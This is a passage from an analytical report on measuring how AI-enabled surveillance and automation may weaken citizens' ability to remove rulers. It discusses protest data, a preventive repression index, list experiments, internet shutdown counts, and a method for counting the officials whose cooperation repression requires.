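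An earlier campaign makes the explanation less certain. In the first quarter of 2024, protest posts on Douyin also fell by about half, yet Freedom House logged 21% more events than a year earlier. Either the censors of 2026 were better at hiding whole events, or the team had more trouble finding them, or protest really declined. We can't tell which from the published counts, so neither the rise in 2025 nor the fall in 2026 is a sound measure of how free people are to protest.

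In June 2026, residents of Chongqing gathered outside the home of a man whom activists accused of torturing cats and dogs. Police detained some of the protesters on the first day, which drew more people, and the protest lasted until a crackdown on the fourth day. In August 2025, police in Jiangyou broke up a protest over the bullying of a schoolgirl. Thousands came out that evening, and some chanted "give us back democracy". Freedom House has found at least 30 cases since 2024 in which hundreds of people protested over harm to one victim.

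In these cases, surveillance did not stop strangers from gathering within hours. They had no organisers for the police to arrest in advance, and the first arrests made people angrier. But the police cleared the streets within days, and protesters aimed most of their anger at local officials. The police also seem to be intervening more often. The monitor found signs of repression in at least 25% of labour protests in 2024 and 2025, up from 13% in 2023.

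### What carries over to stronger AI

The direction of these effects is more likely to hold under advanced AI than their size. Rulers who learned more about their opponents used more targeted repression, and police who faced unrest bought more surveillance. Both happened because information about people became cheaper to collect and more useful, and better AI should continue that trend. The drop in police hiring is also likely to continue, since newer systems can do more of the desk work.

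The estimated effect sizes do not carry over to advanced AI, because they come from small changes in older tools. If each additional unit of digital repression lowered the yearly risk of collapse by 1.3 percentage points, three more units would take it from 3.7% to below zero, which is impossible. The effect must therefore level off at some point, though it could accelerate first. Where protests depend on a few people willing to go first, small increases in fear may change nothing for years, until one deters those people and protest ends completely.

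The near-zero effect on survival within regimes is no more reassuring, because it comes from a period when every autocrat still needed large numbers of police and soldiers to act on what surveillance found. No regime in the data had automated the use of force, which is the change that would matter most. The data also don't show what happens when protesters have capable AI of their own.

Governments are already using AI in ways that the six-part index would miss. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported disrupting a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that had misused its Claude models. It also describes Hong Kong's announced plans for an AI-powered "City Brain", which the organisation fears could add to the surveillance of politically sensitive people. Such systems can read, summarise and connect records, work that once needed a trained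 analyst, but the index would measure only how much a government monitors, filters and shuts down.

Repeating the weather test would be more useful than repeating the regime study with newer data, because regimes so rarely collapse. The weather test compares hundreds of prefectures every quarter, so it could detect a change in a few years rather than a few decades. It could also distinguish police forces that have adopted newer AI from those that still use only facial recognition. But it would need a record of unrest that censors can't shrink, which neither news reports nor the China Dissent Monitor can now provide.

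## Measuring dissent that is prevented or hidden

In March 2011, Zimbabwe's opposition planned a march against the government. The authorities deployed riot police and arrested organisers, and nobody marched. In August 2018, after a disputed election, soldiers fired on crowds and the foreign media published pictures of it. A count of protests or casualties would record far more repression in 2018, even though the government stopped people from gathering at all in 2011.

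Effective repression leaves little to count, so a quiet country may be content, like Norvia, or frightened, like Sudria. The count can also be low because the government hid what it did. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, compared two yearly records from Brazil's military regime between 1964 and 1979. One was the number of political killings, which the regime concealed and a truth commission documented decades later. The other was the share of submitted books that censors banned, which the regime barely tried to hide. The two tended to move in opposite directions (correlation −0.45), so a Brazilian who judged the regime by its censorship could have thought it was relaxing in years when it was killing more people. Sixteen years is a short record, however, and book bans are only one kind of visible repression.

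### Surprise as a sign of prevention

If a government blocks every protest it expects, only the protests it did not expect will take place. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) uses a model based on this idea to measure prevention without observing it directly.

1. Citizens either have a grievance or do not. If they do, the opposition can announce a protest, plan one secretly, or do nothing. An announcement costs nothing, but the government is certain to hear it. Secret planning takes effort.
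2. The government gathers clues, for instance from informers, and estimates how likely a protest is.
3. It can block the protest, perhaps by closing a square or cutting off the internet. This costs it *ρ*, because it disrupts business and ties up police. A protest that goes ahead costs it *L* on average, counting both the risk of revolution and the price of suppressing the crowd.
4. It blocks whenever the estimated probability is above the cutoff

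$$p^*=\min\left(\frac{\rho}{L},\,1\right)$$

Andirin and colleagues call 1 − *p*\* the government's preventiveness, where *p*\* is the probability above which the government blocks a protest. If blocking does the government 2 units of harm and a protest does 10, the government blocks any protest that is more than 20% likely, and its preventiveness is 0.8. If blocking does more harm than a protest would, the government never blocks, so its preventiveness is 0 and the opposition has no reason to plan in secret. So when organisers announce a protest and then hold it, this shows that the government was willing to let a protest happen.

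### From travel warnings to a monthly index

Measuring this requires a record of which protests people knew about beforehand. Andirin and colleagues used alerts from Crisis24, a company that warns businesses about disruption such as storms, strikes and unrest. They searched the alerts from 2010 to 2019 for protests and counted a protest as anticipated if an alert had mentioned it at least a day before it happened. A country's index for a month is 0 if at least one anticipated protest took place and 1 if none did. The average country had a protest in 49% of months and an anticipated protest in 32%.

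Suppose that Norvia and Sudria each had twelve small protests last year, one a month.

| | Norvia | Sudria |
|---|---|---|
| Protests | 12 | 12 |
| Protests announced in advance | 9 | 1 |
| Months scoring 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Average index for the year | 0.25 | 0.92 |

The index distinguishes between two countries with the same number of protests. But it depends on the number of months with an announced protest, not on the share of protests that organisers announced. If all nine of Norvia's announced protests had fallen in March, its average would also have been 0.92.

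A month with no protest also scores 1. If Norvians were so content that nobody protested all year, Norvia would get the worst possible score. Andirin and colleagues therefore treat the index as an upper limit on preventiveness. A low score is good evidence that a government tolerates protest, while a high score could reflect prevention, contentment or protesters' habit of planning in secret. They tried to tighten the limit by also forecasting protests from web searches, news and social media, but the results hardly changed.

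The alerts also miss many protests. They included only 24% of the protests that a specialist had recorded in large Iranian cities, although they covered 89% of the months in which a country had a severe natural disaster, compared with 38% for the most similar public database. Each announced protest that the alerts miss can make a government seem to prevent more protests than it does.

### How the index behaved under martial law

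Bahrain's rulers declared martial law in March 2011 and lifted it in June. The index spiked during those months even though protests and clashes continued, so the spike did not simply reflect an absence of protest. Thailand's martial law formally ended in April 2015, but the index returned to 1 in several later months, which matches news reports that the restrictions continued.

Andirin and colleagues combined seven such episodes. In the six months after repression actually tightened, the index was 0.37 higher on average. When they assigned the episodes to random countries and dates, the increase exceeded 0.17 only 2.5% of the time. When they used the official date of each emergency, the increase was only 0.15, which could be due to chance. The researchers chose the "actual" dates from news accounts and picked episodes with clear evidence of prevention, so the larger figure may overstate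 how well the index works.

The share of months with visible suppression fell by 19 percentage points as repression tightened. An analyst counting beatings and arrests would have concluded that repression was easing.

### More revenue, more prevention

Preventiveness rose by 1.3 percentage points when government revenue rose by about 10%. Revenue can depend on politics, so Andirin and colleagues also looked at world prices for each country's commodity exports, which most governments can't influence. A 10% rise in those prices increased preventiveness by about 4.5 points. Suppression did not increase in the same way. A ruler who gets richer from oil exports may therefore become harder to challenge without any rise in arrests at protests.

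Foreign governments seem to respond mainly to violence they can see. In months with protest but neither prevention nor suppression, the chance that they would announce sanctions over human rights or democracy was about 0.65%. That chance was about half a percentage point higher in the month after suppression, but no higher in the month after prevention, though the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. In 2021 the United States imposed sanctions on Cuba after security forces violently suppressed protesters in July, but not after government agents and supporters confined dissidents to their homes in November. In the model, punishing only suppression gives a government more reason to stop protests before they start.

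### What AI would do to the index

A government with better forecasts could stop more protests without any change in its index. The cutoff for blocking a protest depends on how much blocking it or allowing it would hurt the government, not on how good the government's information is. Suppose the government blocks any protest that is more than 50% likely. Its informers' reports make a secretly planned march look 30% likely, so the police do nothing and the march goes ahead. If AI that reads the organisers' messages raises the estimate to 90%, the police close the square. The index is 1 with or without the AI, because this government already blocked every announced protest.

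AI could lower the index even while making the ruler safer. The model treats all protests as equally dangerous, but a government that could tell them apart might allow a farmers' march over rubber prices and stop a protest that threatened its rule. That month would still score 0, because a single announced march is enough for that score.

The people who write the alerts can use AI too. If it helps them foresee more protests, more will count as anticipated, and the index will fall even if no government has changed its behavior. Anyone using such an index to follow a trend would need to run the old forecasting method alongside the new one for a few years.

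Secret planning with AI would distort the index in the opposite direction. If software on an organiser's own phone can plan routes and coordinate dozens of small groups, secrecy becomes easier, and cautious organisers in a tolerant country may stop announcing their protests. The index would then rise even though the country was no less tolerant. In a country that blocks every announced protest, more secret ones would take place, so the number of protests would rise while the index stayed at 1. Reading the index alongside the protest count would help to catch this second error. Organisers may already be adapting. *Seeing Protest Before It Happens* (2026) reports preliminary results that link predictive monitoring to less mobilisation and to systematic changes in how organisers work.

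### When technology helps both sides

Dragu and Lupu's model also predicts how a ruler's chance of falling changes. A government chooses how much effort to put into prevention, an opposition group chooses how much to put into organising, and the same technology helps both. The ruler falls only if prevention fails and the opposition then wins.

In the simplest version, the government stops the opposition early with probability *r*, at a cost of *r*²/2*t*, where *t* is the level of technology. An opposition that gets past this wins with probability *p*, at a cost of *p*²/2*t*. The government values staying in power at 1, and the opposition values removing it at 1. Each side's best choice, given what it expects from the other, is

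$$r=tp, \qquad p=t(1-r)$$

So the government does more when it expects a stronger opposition, but the opposition does less when it expects more prevention. Solving the two equations together gives

$$r=\frac{t^2}{1+t^2},\qquad p=\frac{t}{1+t^2},\qquad P(\text{ruler falls})=(1-r)\,p=\frac{t}{(1+t^2)^2}$$

| Level of technology (*t*) | Chance that prevention works | Chance that an opposition wins once it has formed | Chance that the ruler falls |
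|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

Technology at first raises the ruler's risk of falling, but beyond about *t* = 0.58 it lowers that risk. The success rate of campaigns that get started would not show most of this change, because it is 40% at both *t* = 0.5 and *t* = 2, while the ruler's risk of falling drops by three-quarters between those two points.

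We can't use the turning point to date anything, because *t* has no units and nobody knows which side of the turning point a given country is on. The turning point also depends on assuming that technology cuts both sides' costs equally. In the general version, the ruler's risk can rise or fall. But prevention increases in every version, even if the technology helps only the opposition, because the government expects more trouble and acts earlier.

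Dragu and Lupu conclude that a fall in killings and other violent abuses may partly result from better prevention of dissent, since soldiers have fewer protesters to shoot when there are fewer protests. They also point out that a ruler's choice of technology can be informative. A government that can choose which technologies to allow should block those that only help people organise and allow those that make prevention easier. If such a government promotes a new messaging app, it probably expects the app to make its rule more secure.

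### Estimating hidden repression from opinion polls

Titova and colleagues try to estimate all repression, including what the government hides and what it achieves by frightening people out of organising. In their model, the public learns about repression only when the government reveals it, and then thinks somewhat worse of the activists. Let *q* be the public's estimate of the chance that the activists' success would benefit them, *q*′ the same estimate after people have seen repression, and *V* the share of days with visible repression. Total repression on a scale from 0 to 1 is then

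$$R=1-\frac{q-q'}{1-q}\,V$$

They found that visible repression in Russia rose from 2020 to 2025 while *R* stayed close to 1. They suggest that the government hid more of its repression in the earlier years, particularly before it invaded Ukraine.

The formula would produce almost the same result for many other countries. Suppose that approval of the opposition falls from 35% to 33% after a month in which repression was visible on 40% of days. *R* is then 1 − (0.02 ÷ 0.65) × 0.4, or about 0.99. If opinion does not change or nobody sees any repression, *R* is exactly 1. A free country could therefore get the maximum score, because the formula assumes a government that represses people and sometimes hides it. The Russian figures, which Titova and colleagues present as a proof of concept, are not good evidence that repression was already near its maximum in 2020.

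Their opinion data came from VCIOM, a polling firm with ties to the Russian government. People may not tell the truth even to an independent pollster.

### List experiments

A list experiment lets people reveal a sensitive view without stating it. In January 2015, researchers showed a random half of a sample of Russians the names of three politicians and asked how many of them they supported, but not which ones. The other half saw the same three names plus Vladimir Putin. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. Because chance alone decided who saw which list, the difference estimates Putin's support:

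$$1.92-1.11=0.81$$

The estimate of 81% was close to the 86% who said they supported Putin when asked directly. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022 and found much bigger gaps (*Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, 2023). In June 2022, four months after the invasion of Ukraine, 84% said they supported Putin when asked directly, but the list estimate was only 63%.

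Some or all of Putin's 21-point gap may come from the list method rather than from lying. Frye and colleagues also ran the experiment with Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, whom Russians have no obvious reason to fear criticising. Castro's support was 54% when they asked directly and 40% on the list. People seem to undercount when a list is longer, whoever is on it. If undercounting explains all of Castro's gap and affects Putin equally, 7 points of Putin's gap remain, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. When the researchers used a list of everyday statements instead of politicians, Castro's gap was slightly larger than Putin's. They judge that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some lying.

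The results for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny are more relevant to removal capacity. In early 2021, about a fifth of Russians said they supported him when asked directly, and the lists gave similar figures. If the lists also undercounted his supporters, more people supported him than admitted it.

Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported in 2024 that more than 90% of people in China said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, while list experiments gave estimates of 50% to 70%. They also estimated that fear of repression keeps about 40% of people from joining protests against the regime. If the list experiments undercounted support as much as those in Russia did, that could account for much of the difference. The protest estimate is closer to what an assessor of Sudria needs, because it concerns what people would do rather than whom they like.

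The method has other weaknesses:

- List estimates are imprecise. With about 1,600 respondents, the Russian ones had margins of error of around 10 points, compared with about 2 for the direct question. Cutting that to 3 points would take nearly 18,000 people.
- It exposes some of the people it should protect. Someone who supports nobody on the list has to answer "none", which tells the interviewer that they don't support Putin. Frye and colleagues found little sign that this changed their estimates much, but it is a risk in a country where most politicians are unpopular.
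- The direction of the error can change. In an online survey, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022), in *Endogenous Popularity*, found signs that a similar list exaggerated Putin's support.
- People can refuse to take part. Only 43% of those approached in June 2022 cooperated. If 84% of them supported Putin but only 60% of the others did, his true support would have been about 70%, and no list could have revealed this.

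### Whether people still believe in anonymity

A list protects people only if nobody can guess their views on the other items. Suppose a man answers "two", and someone has used an AI system to infer from his posts and donations that he supports two of the three other politicians. That person can then infer that he doesn't support the president. Researchers can create the same problem. Frye and colleagues recommend checking the method by asking people directly about the other names, but if the same person answers both questions, subtracting the direct answers from the list total may reveal whether that person supports the president.

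People's beliefs about surveillance matter even more than what the state can actually do. A woman who thinks the interviewer's tablet is recording her voice, or that the state can match her answers to her phone, may add the president to her count whatever the researchers promise. The Russian surveys had switched from paper to tablets by 2020. Frye and colleagues don't know whether this affected the results, and they didn't design their experiments to find out.

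Pollsters could test whether fear of surveillance makes people hide dissent by randomly assigning them to one of two survey methods. Half would answer on a tablet, and the other half would mark an unsigned slip of paper and drop it into a box with hundreds of others. If 30% opposed the ruler on paper but only 15% did on the tablet, about half of those willing to oppose the ruler on paper would hide their opposition on a tablet. Repeating the test every year would show whether fear of surveillance was growing, even if stated support for the ruler never changed. However, people who suspect hidden cameras or fingerprinting may not trust the box either, so a small gap could mean that people trust both methods or neither.

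## Choosing the indicators and finding the data

Someone assessing Sudria could download hundreds of statistics about it, from the size of its army to the speed of its internet. Most are irrelevant to whether Sudrians could remove their president, and others, such as the number of arrests at protests, are ambiguous.

### Four tests for an indicator

An indicator is worth collecting if it passes four tests:

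- It tracks a named mechanism. The number of cameras in a city means little until someone explains whom they deter, and from doing what.
- It moves before removals do. A count of mutinies fails, because a mutiny is often part of the removal itself.
- Outsiders can observe it in a closed country. A survey of soldiers' loyalty would fail in Sudria.
- It is hard to fake. A constitution can forbid the army to fire on civilians, but writing that sentence costs a ruler nothing.

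Freedom House's yearly scores for internet freedom do badly on the second test. In *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025), Kenya had the steepest decline, after its government responded to mass protests in June 2024 by cutting the internet for about seven hours and arresting hundreds of people. Bangladesh improved the most, because an uprising had driven out its leaders. Both changes followed protests, so Sudria, where nobody dares to protest, could keep a steady score for years.

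The last two tests often conflict, since what a government publishes is easy to observe but also easy to fake. The best compromise is usually information the government produces for its own use. For example, a police force that misdescribes what it wants in a public tender may receive the wrong equipment.

### Being able to repress and doing it

Counting internet shutdowns measures how often a government uses that power, but a society's capacity to remove a bad ruler depends mostly on what the government could do if people tried. A government that can cut off the internet in an hour may never need to, so a low count doesn't show that it lacks the power.

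*Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) describes several changes that increased a government's capacity to monitor, censor or shut down the internet before the government used that capacity. In July 2025, Kyrgyzstan's president ordered every internet provider to send international traffic through one state-owned company, which makes the traffic much easier to monitor and censor. In February 2026, Russia authorised its security service to shut down the internet whenever the president issues a decree. Bangladesh had its first year without a shutdown since 2016, but its capacity to impose one may not have changed, because the government has not published the final text of a law that reportedly bans shutdowns.

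Iran has also increased its capacity to block protests by selling selected customers access to the global internet while most people are cut off. Shutdowns used to hurt businesses and officials whom the ruler needed, so exempting them makes a long shutdown easier to sustain. In the model behind the preventive repression index, a government blocks more protests when blocking them is easier.

AI makes the distinction more important because new capacity may require no new equipment. A software update can turn cameras that only record into cameras that recognise faces. An assessor therefore has to ask what the existing cameras, databases and laws would allow on a day's notice.

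### Expert ratings

V-Dem asks experts to rate countries every year on elections, the executive and civil society, among other things. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025 and no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. V-Dem is the best starting point for elections and freedom of assembly because it covers nearly every country and goes back decades. However, its ratings describe the situation in December and don't come out until the following March, and its national averages can't show details such as whether one loyal brigade guards the capital.

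The Digital Society Project, which supplied the ratings that Frantz and colleagues used, is more useful for separating what a government can do from what it does. *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) lists separate questions on whether a government can filter or shut down the internet and whether it does so. It also lists questions on social media monitoring, arrests for political posts, and how well the government and political parties can each protect themselves from cyberattacks, but none on facial recognition.

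A small change in these ratings is weak evidence. Mechkova and colleagues aim for at least five experts per question and advise against using a score from three or fewer. Scores also shift between editions as experts come and go. Suppose Sudria's capacity to shut down the internet rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of

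$$\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}\approx 0.42$$

so there is only about a 76% chance that capacity rose at all. Experts may also judge capacity by what they have seen a government do, in which case an unused power would go unrated.

Vesteinsson reports the latest results from Freedom House's internet freedom index, which scores each country out of 100 using 21 questions. From June 2025 to May 2026, internet freedom declined in 16 of 38 countries and improved in 8. A year earlier, it had declined in 27 of 72. The share of countries in decline rose from 38% to 42%, but this does not show a trend because the two figures cover different sets of countries. Freedom House had paused its coverage of the other 34. Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* reports that the organisation had lost government funding and ended its longstanding contracts with researchers. An indicator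 that depends on one funder can disappear when an assessor needs it, so it is worth having two sources for anything important.

### Shutdowns and blocked websites

Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* counts 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Myanmar had 95, India 65 and Iran 11. These figures come from news reports, official orders, traffic measurements and local activists.

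The number of shutdowns is a poor measure of how much they hinder protest. Under Access Now's (2023) rules, one shutdown is a disruption of more than an hour, or a series of disruptions with the same cause, method and perpetrator. Kenya's seven-hour shutdown and the 88 days for which Iran cut off most of its people in 2026 would therefore each count as one, although Iran's lasted about 300 times as long. Hours multiplied by the number of people affected would be a better measure.

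The count can also miss most shutdowns. Access Now had verified only 20 shutdowns by Russia in 2025, although early information suggested hundreds or thousands.

Two technical projects can help fill the gaps. IODA, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, usually detects within minutes when whole networks go offline, but it can't always distinguish a government shutdown from a power cut. OONI, a nonprofit organisation, has volunteers run an app that tests whether their connection blocks particular sites. It can detect the blocking of a single messaging app, which IODA would miss. But it needs volunteers in the country, and running the app in Sudria could be dangerous.

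### Protest records

The most widely used protest data come from ACLED, which collects reports of protests and political violence from news media, local partners and social media. It publishes updates weekly and records whether police intervened or used excessive force. GDELT, the news database used in the Chinese facial recognition study, is faster but less reliable, because software classifies the events.

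Both miss protests that the police prevent or censors hide, so a change in the kinds of protest recorded is more informative than the total. If farmers still protest over prices but nobody has held an announced march in the capital for two years, the government has probably changed what it permits.

### Following the purchases

Purchases are attractive leading indicators because a government has to buy a system before using it. Police tenders worked well for measuring facial recognition in China. Export licences should serve the same purpose for countries that import their surveillance technology.

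Europe's licence records are hard to use. Mulassano, in *Dual-use goods*, reports 320 applications in 2024 to export cyber-surveillance products from the European Union. The figure appeared in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), dated June 25, almost eighteen months after 2024 ended. The same report lists 487 transactions that governments refused, but these include every kind of product with both civilian and military uses, not just cyber-surveillance.

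The published tables also list products and destinations separately, so they show that there were applications to export phone-interception systems and applications to export to Rwanda, but not whether any application was for both. To get around this, Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) describes requesting the underlying records from all 27 member states, seven of which provided them. Poland's records for 2023 contained only applications for phone-interception systems and no refusals, so Poland must have licensed exports of these systems to every destination on its list, including Rwanda. Bulgaria's records showed that Azerbaijan had received spyware, interception systems or both. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, provided no records.

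These records would miss much of the AI that matters most. Facial recognition and video surveillance are not on the European list of controlled cyber-surveillance products, though a catch-all clause can cover them if the exporter recognises a risk of repression. The records also exclude anything a government buys from China or makes itself.

Spyware alerts are evidence that spyware has been used, so they may reveal an unreported purchase. In November 2026, Access Now reported that Apple had alerted victims of spyware in 99 countries. But an alert shows only where the victim was and doesn't identify who was spying. For example, researchers cited by Human Rights Watch found strong evidence that Azerbaijan had hacked people in Armenia.

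### What can be documented in democracies

The V-Dem Institute reports that six of the ten countries it newly identified as becoming more autocratic are in Europe and North America. It is therefore worth looking for warning signs in democracies while their elections still work, as well as in autocracies.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, June 2026) is useful here because it breaks AI systems down into features that an outsider can check. One is whether police can use data that citizens gave the state for another purpose. Moscow introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, as a convenient way to pay for the metro. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and some past protesters reported being arrested before major holidays, when no protest had begun. Sfera also draws on passport records. Privacy International,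 a British campaign group, reported in August 2025 that British police were secretly running many more facial recognition searches on passport and immigration databases.

Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (October 2026) covers five technologies: facial recognition, phone extraction, spyware, social media monitoring and mass interception. Its chapter on spyware includes Poland, Greece and the American immigration agency ICE alongside Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Privacy International's summary, published by EDRi as *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*, also describes governments that ban face coverings at protests to make facial recognition easier. An assessor can check whether any country has such a ban by reading its laws.

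Neither work can show how common these practices are, because both cover only cases that already looked worrying. They also don't show that the practices have made rulers harder to remove. British police, for example, were using facial recognition vans well before voters removed the government in 2024.

Comparing countries by the number of documented features would also be misleading. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, points out that more technical detail was available on China's policing platform in Xinjiang than on the licence plate readers that the company Flock Safety runs in the United States. An assessor should therefore record "unknown" separately from "no". Suppose that on ten questions Norvia has four worrying answers, five reassuring ones and one unknown, while Sudria has three worrying answers and seven unknowns. Counting unknowns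 as "no" would make Norvia look worse, but the true number of worrying answers could be 4 or 5 for Norvia and anywhere from 3 to 10 for Sudria.

### Fourteen indicators

| Channel | Quantity | Source | Frequency | Warning sign | Main way it misleads | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defection | People needed for a mass arrest or to fire on a crowd | Police plans, footage, tenders, trials, defectors | Yearly | Falls to a number the ruler could hand-pick | Includes people who are present but unnecessary | To build |
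| Defection | Size, pay and recruitment of the unit guarding the capital | Defence yearbooks, budgets, local press | Yearly | Grows as the regular army shrinks | Budgets omit bonuses and favours | Partly exists |
| Defection, protest | Share of steps from detection to punishment done without a person | As for people needed | Yearly | Software begins to choose whom to arrest or to use force | Token human checks look real | To build |
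| Officials | Share of identified leakers still in post after a year | Trials, press, exile groups | Yearly, pooled over five years | Falls | Leakers nobody identified are missing | To build |
| Officials | Independent bodies that can alter or switch off state AI | Laws, contracts, audits | With each new system | One office controls everything | Some powers exist only on paper | To build |
| Elections | Rival parties' access to signed local counts | Election law, observers | Before each election | Officials withdraw the copies | A ruler can lose and stay | Exists, but scattered |
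| Elections, protest | Gap between the AI that government and opposition can use | Model tests, access rules, interviews | Every six months | Opposition can use only monitored models | Access is not skill | To build |
| Economic withdrawal | Months a ruler could pay essential staff during a general strike | Finance ministry, central bank, past strikes | Quarterly | Exceeds strikers' savings | Hidden reserves and foreign loans | To build from existing data |
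| Protest | Preventive repression index | Travel-risk alerts | Monthly | Rises as visible violence falls | A contented country scores badly | Exists for 2010–2019 |
| Protest | Protests by type and police response | ACLED | Weekly | Announced marches in the capital stop | Censors hide events | Exists |
| Protest | Capacity to filter or shut down the internet | Digital Society Project | Yearly | Rises while use stays flat | Experts may infer capacity from use | Exists |
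| Protest | Hours of shutdown multiplied by people affected | Access Now, IODA, OONI | Monthly | Rises around planned protests | Falls if the ruler no longer needs shutdowns | To build from existing data |
| Protest, officials | Contracts for surveillance and for linking databases | Tenders, export licences | Quarterly; exports yearly | Police gain tax, health or passport data | Secret and domestic purchases are missing | Partly exists |
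| Protest, elections | Difference between opposition stated on paper and on a tablet | Survey experiment | Yearly | Widens | People may distrust both methods | To build |

None of the fourteen indicators passes all four tests easily. Those that already exist mostly cover protest and the internet, and none measures whether soldiers or officials could still refuse orders. Someone who used only published indices would therefore learn a lot about censorship but very little about defection.

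### Four measures that need definitions

The assessor could measure the share of steps done without a person by following one protester's case through eight steps: noticing the protester, identifying them, deciding to arrest them, sending officers, making the arrest, bringing charges, ordering detention and guarding them. If software does the first four, the share is 50%.

The hard part is deciding when a human check is real. Investigative reports cited in *From Democracies to Autocracies* describe Israeli analysts spending 20 seconds on each target recommended by Lavender, a military AI system, and checking only that the target was male. The army says its analysts verify that targets meet legal criteria. A sensible rule is to count a step as human only if the person has the time, information and authority to say no. The rejection rate is another clue, though a low rate might also mean that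 the software is accurate. A reviewer who has approved 400 cases in a row very probably rejects fewer than 1% of cases.

Cases where someone has switched off a system can help show who has the power to do so. Amsterdam scrapped SlimmeCheck, its software for detecting welfare fraud, after audits found bias and tests showed it did worse than the existing method. In Russia, a 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services, so an outside body would have little legal basis for stopping Sfera. Flock Safety's network is harder to classify. Its many separate customers, such as businesses and neighbourhood associations, own the data collected locally, so officials would find the network hard to dismantle, but informal sharing gives federal agencies access to the data.

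The gap in AI access has two parts, quality and quantity. If the police use a model released this month and the opposition can safely run only one as good as the best model of a year ago, the gap in quality is twelve months. The police might also run 10,000 copies at once while the opposition can afford five. Access should count only if it is safe. Customers of Iran's "Internet Pro" packages have to consent to surveillance, so an activist who reaches a leading model that way should not be counted as having access. The Digital Society Project's separate ratings of governments' and parties' cyber security are the closest existing measure of the gap, but they cover only defence.

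Leakers' survival in post is the share of officials publicly identified as having leaked or refused an order who still have their jobs and their freedom a year later. Reality Winner, who was jailed, would lower the share. Mark Felt would not be counted, because the public did not learn he was a source until 2005. Few officials are publicly identified in this way, so a single year's figure would be almost useless. If four of ten kept their jobs and freedom, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Successful deterrence also reduces the number of cases, so the assessor should report that number next to the share.

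### Counting required cooperators

The number of people whose obedience an act of repression needs comes closest to measuring what AI might change about defection. To count them, an assessor divides the act into steps. For each step *s*, *n* is the number of people who could do it in time and *m* is the smallest number who must obey. If nobody works on two steps, the number of required cooperators is

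$$R=\sum_s m_s$$

and the smallest group that could stop the act by refusing is

$$B=\min_s\,(n_s-m_s+1)$$

The coding sheet would look like this.

| Entry | Rule |
|---|---|
| Act | Describe the result, place and time limit, but not the method. Keep them the same every year. |
| Steps | List every step without which the act would fail. |
| Available (*n*) | Include substitutes, and suppliers abroad if the step needs them within the time limit. |
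| Needed (*m*) | Give the fewest people who could do the step, with a low and a high estimate. |
| Overlaps | Count someone who works on two steps once in *R*, and check whether their refusal would stop both. |
| Formal approvals | Count anyone whose signature is necessary, even if they never read the file. |
| Evidence | Grade A for documents or footage, B for two independent witnesses, C for an estimate. |
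| Gaps | Write "unknown", never zero. |

Two people should fill in the sheet separately and publish any differences. Trials are a promising source of evidence because they may show who identified a defendant and how. Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* found that prosecutors in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas had used material from protest surveillance. It also found that defendants often can't learn how the authorities collected the material, so many entries would remain estimates.

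Suppose the act is to take 400 protesters in Sudria's capital into custody within 48 hours and hold them for two days. Before automation, police surround the square, arrest everyone and take them by bus to a stadium. After automation, police use cameras to identify the protesters and let them go home. Forty teams of four officers then make ten arrests each within the 48 hours.

| Step | Needed before | Refusals that would stop it before | Needed after | Refusals that would stop it after |
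|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 6 of 10 | 5 | 3 of 6 | 4 |
| Find the protesters | 30 of 50 | 21 | 3 of 8 | 6 |
| Arrest them | 400 of 600 | 201 | 160 of 600 | 441 |
| Transport them | 30 of 50 | 21 | Arrest teams do this | – |
| Record names and charges | 40 of 60 | 21 | 4 of 20 | 17 |
| Approve detention | 10 of 15 | 6 | 1 of 15 | 15 |
| Guard them | 120 of 160 | 41 | 60 of 160 | 101 |
| Keep the equipment running | 2 of 6 | 5 | 5 of 7 | 3 |
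| **Whole operation** | **638** | **5** | **236** | **3** |

The number of people who must cooperate falls by 63%. Most of the drop comes from the arrests, even though police officers still make all of them. Software that identifies where people live lets the police spread the arrests over two days. If half of the 600 officers refused, the old operation would fail, but the new one would still have 140 more than it needs. One judge could approve all 400 detentions in a little over two hours by spending 20 seconds on each.

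The smallest group that could stop the operation has also shrunk, from five people to three, and it now consists of engineers. This could make the president more vulnerable if the engineers became disloyal, but three engineers are far easier to hand-pick than 201 police officers. The size of the smallest group can therefore mislead on its own, so an assessor should report both numbers and who is in that group.

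The result depends heavily on a few estimates. If each team could make only five arrests in two days, the police would need 320 officers to make the arrests, which would raise the total from 236 to 396. That is still well below 638, so a report could safely state the direction of the change but not its size.

A government could try to mislead the assessor by sending all 600 officers to every protest, so that its police looked as dependent on mass obedience as before. The best check is to look at a time when many officers were absent, perhaps because of a holiday, an epidemic or an emergency elsewhere. If 200 officers made as many arrests then as 600 usually do, the other 400 were not needed.

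## Combining the indicators and testing them on past cases

An assessor who has filled in all fourteen indicators for a country still needs a rule for combining the four channels into a single estimate of its removal capacity. The common rules produce very different estimates.

### Three ways to combine the channels

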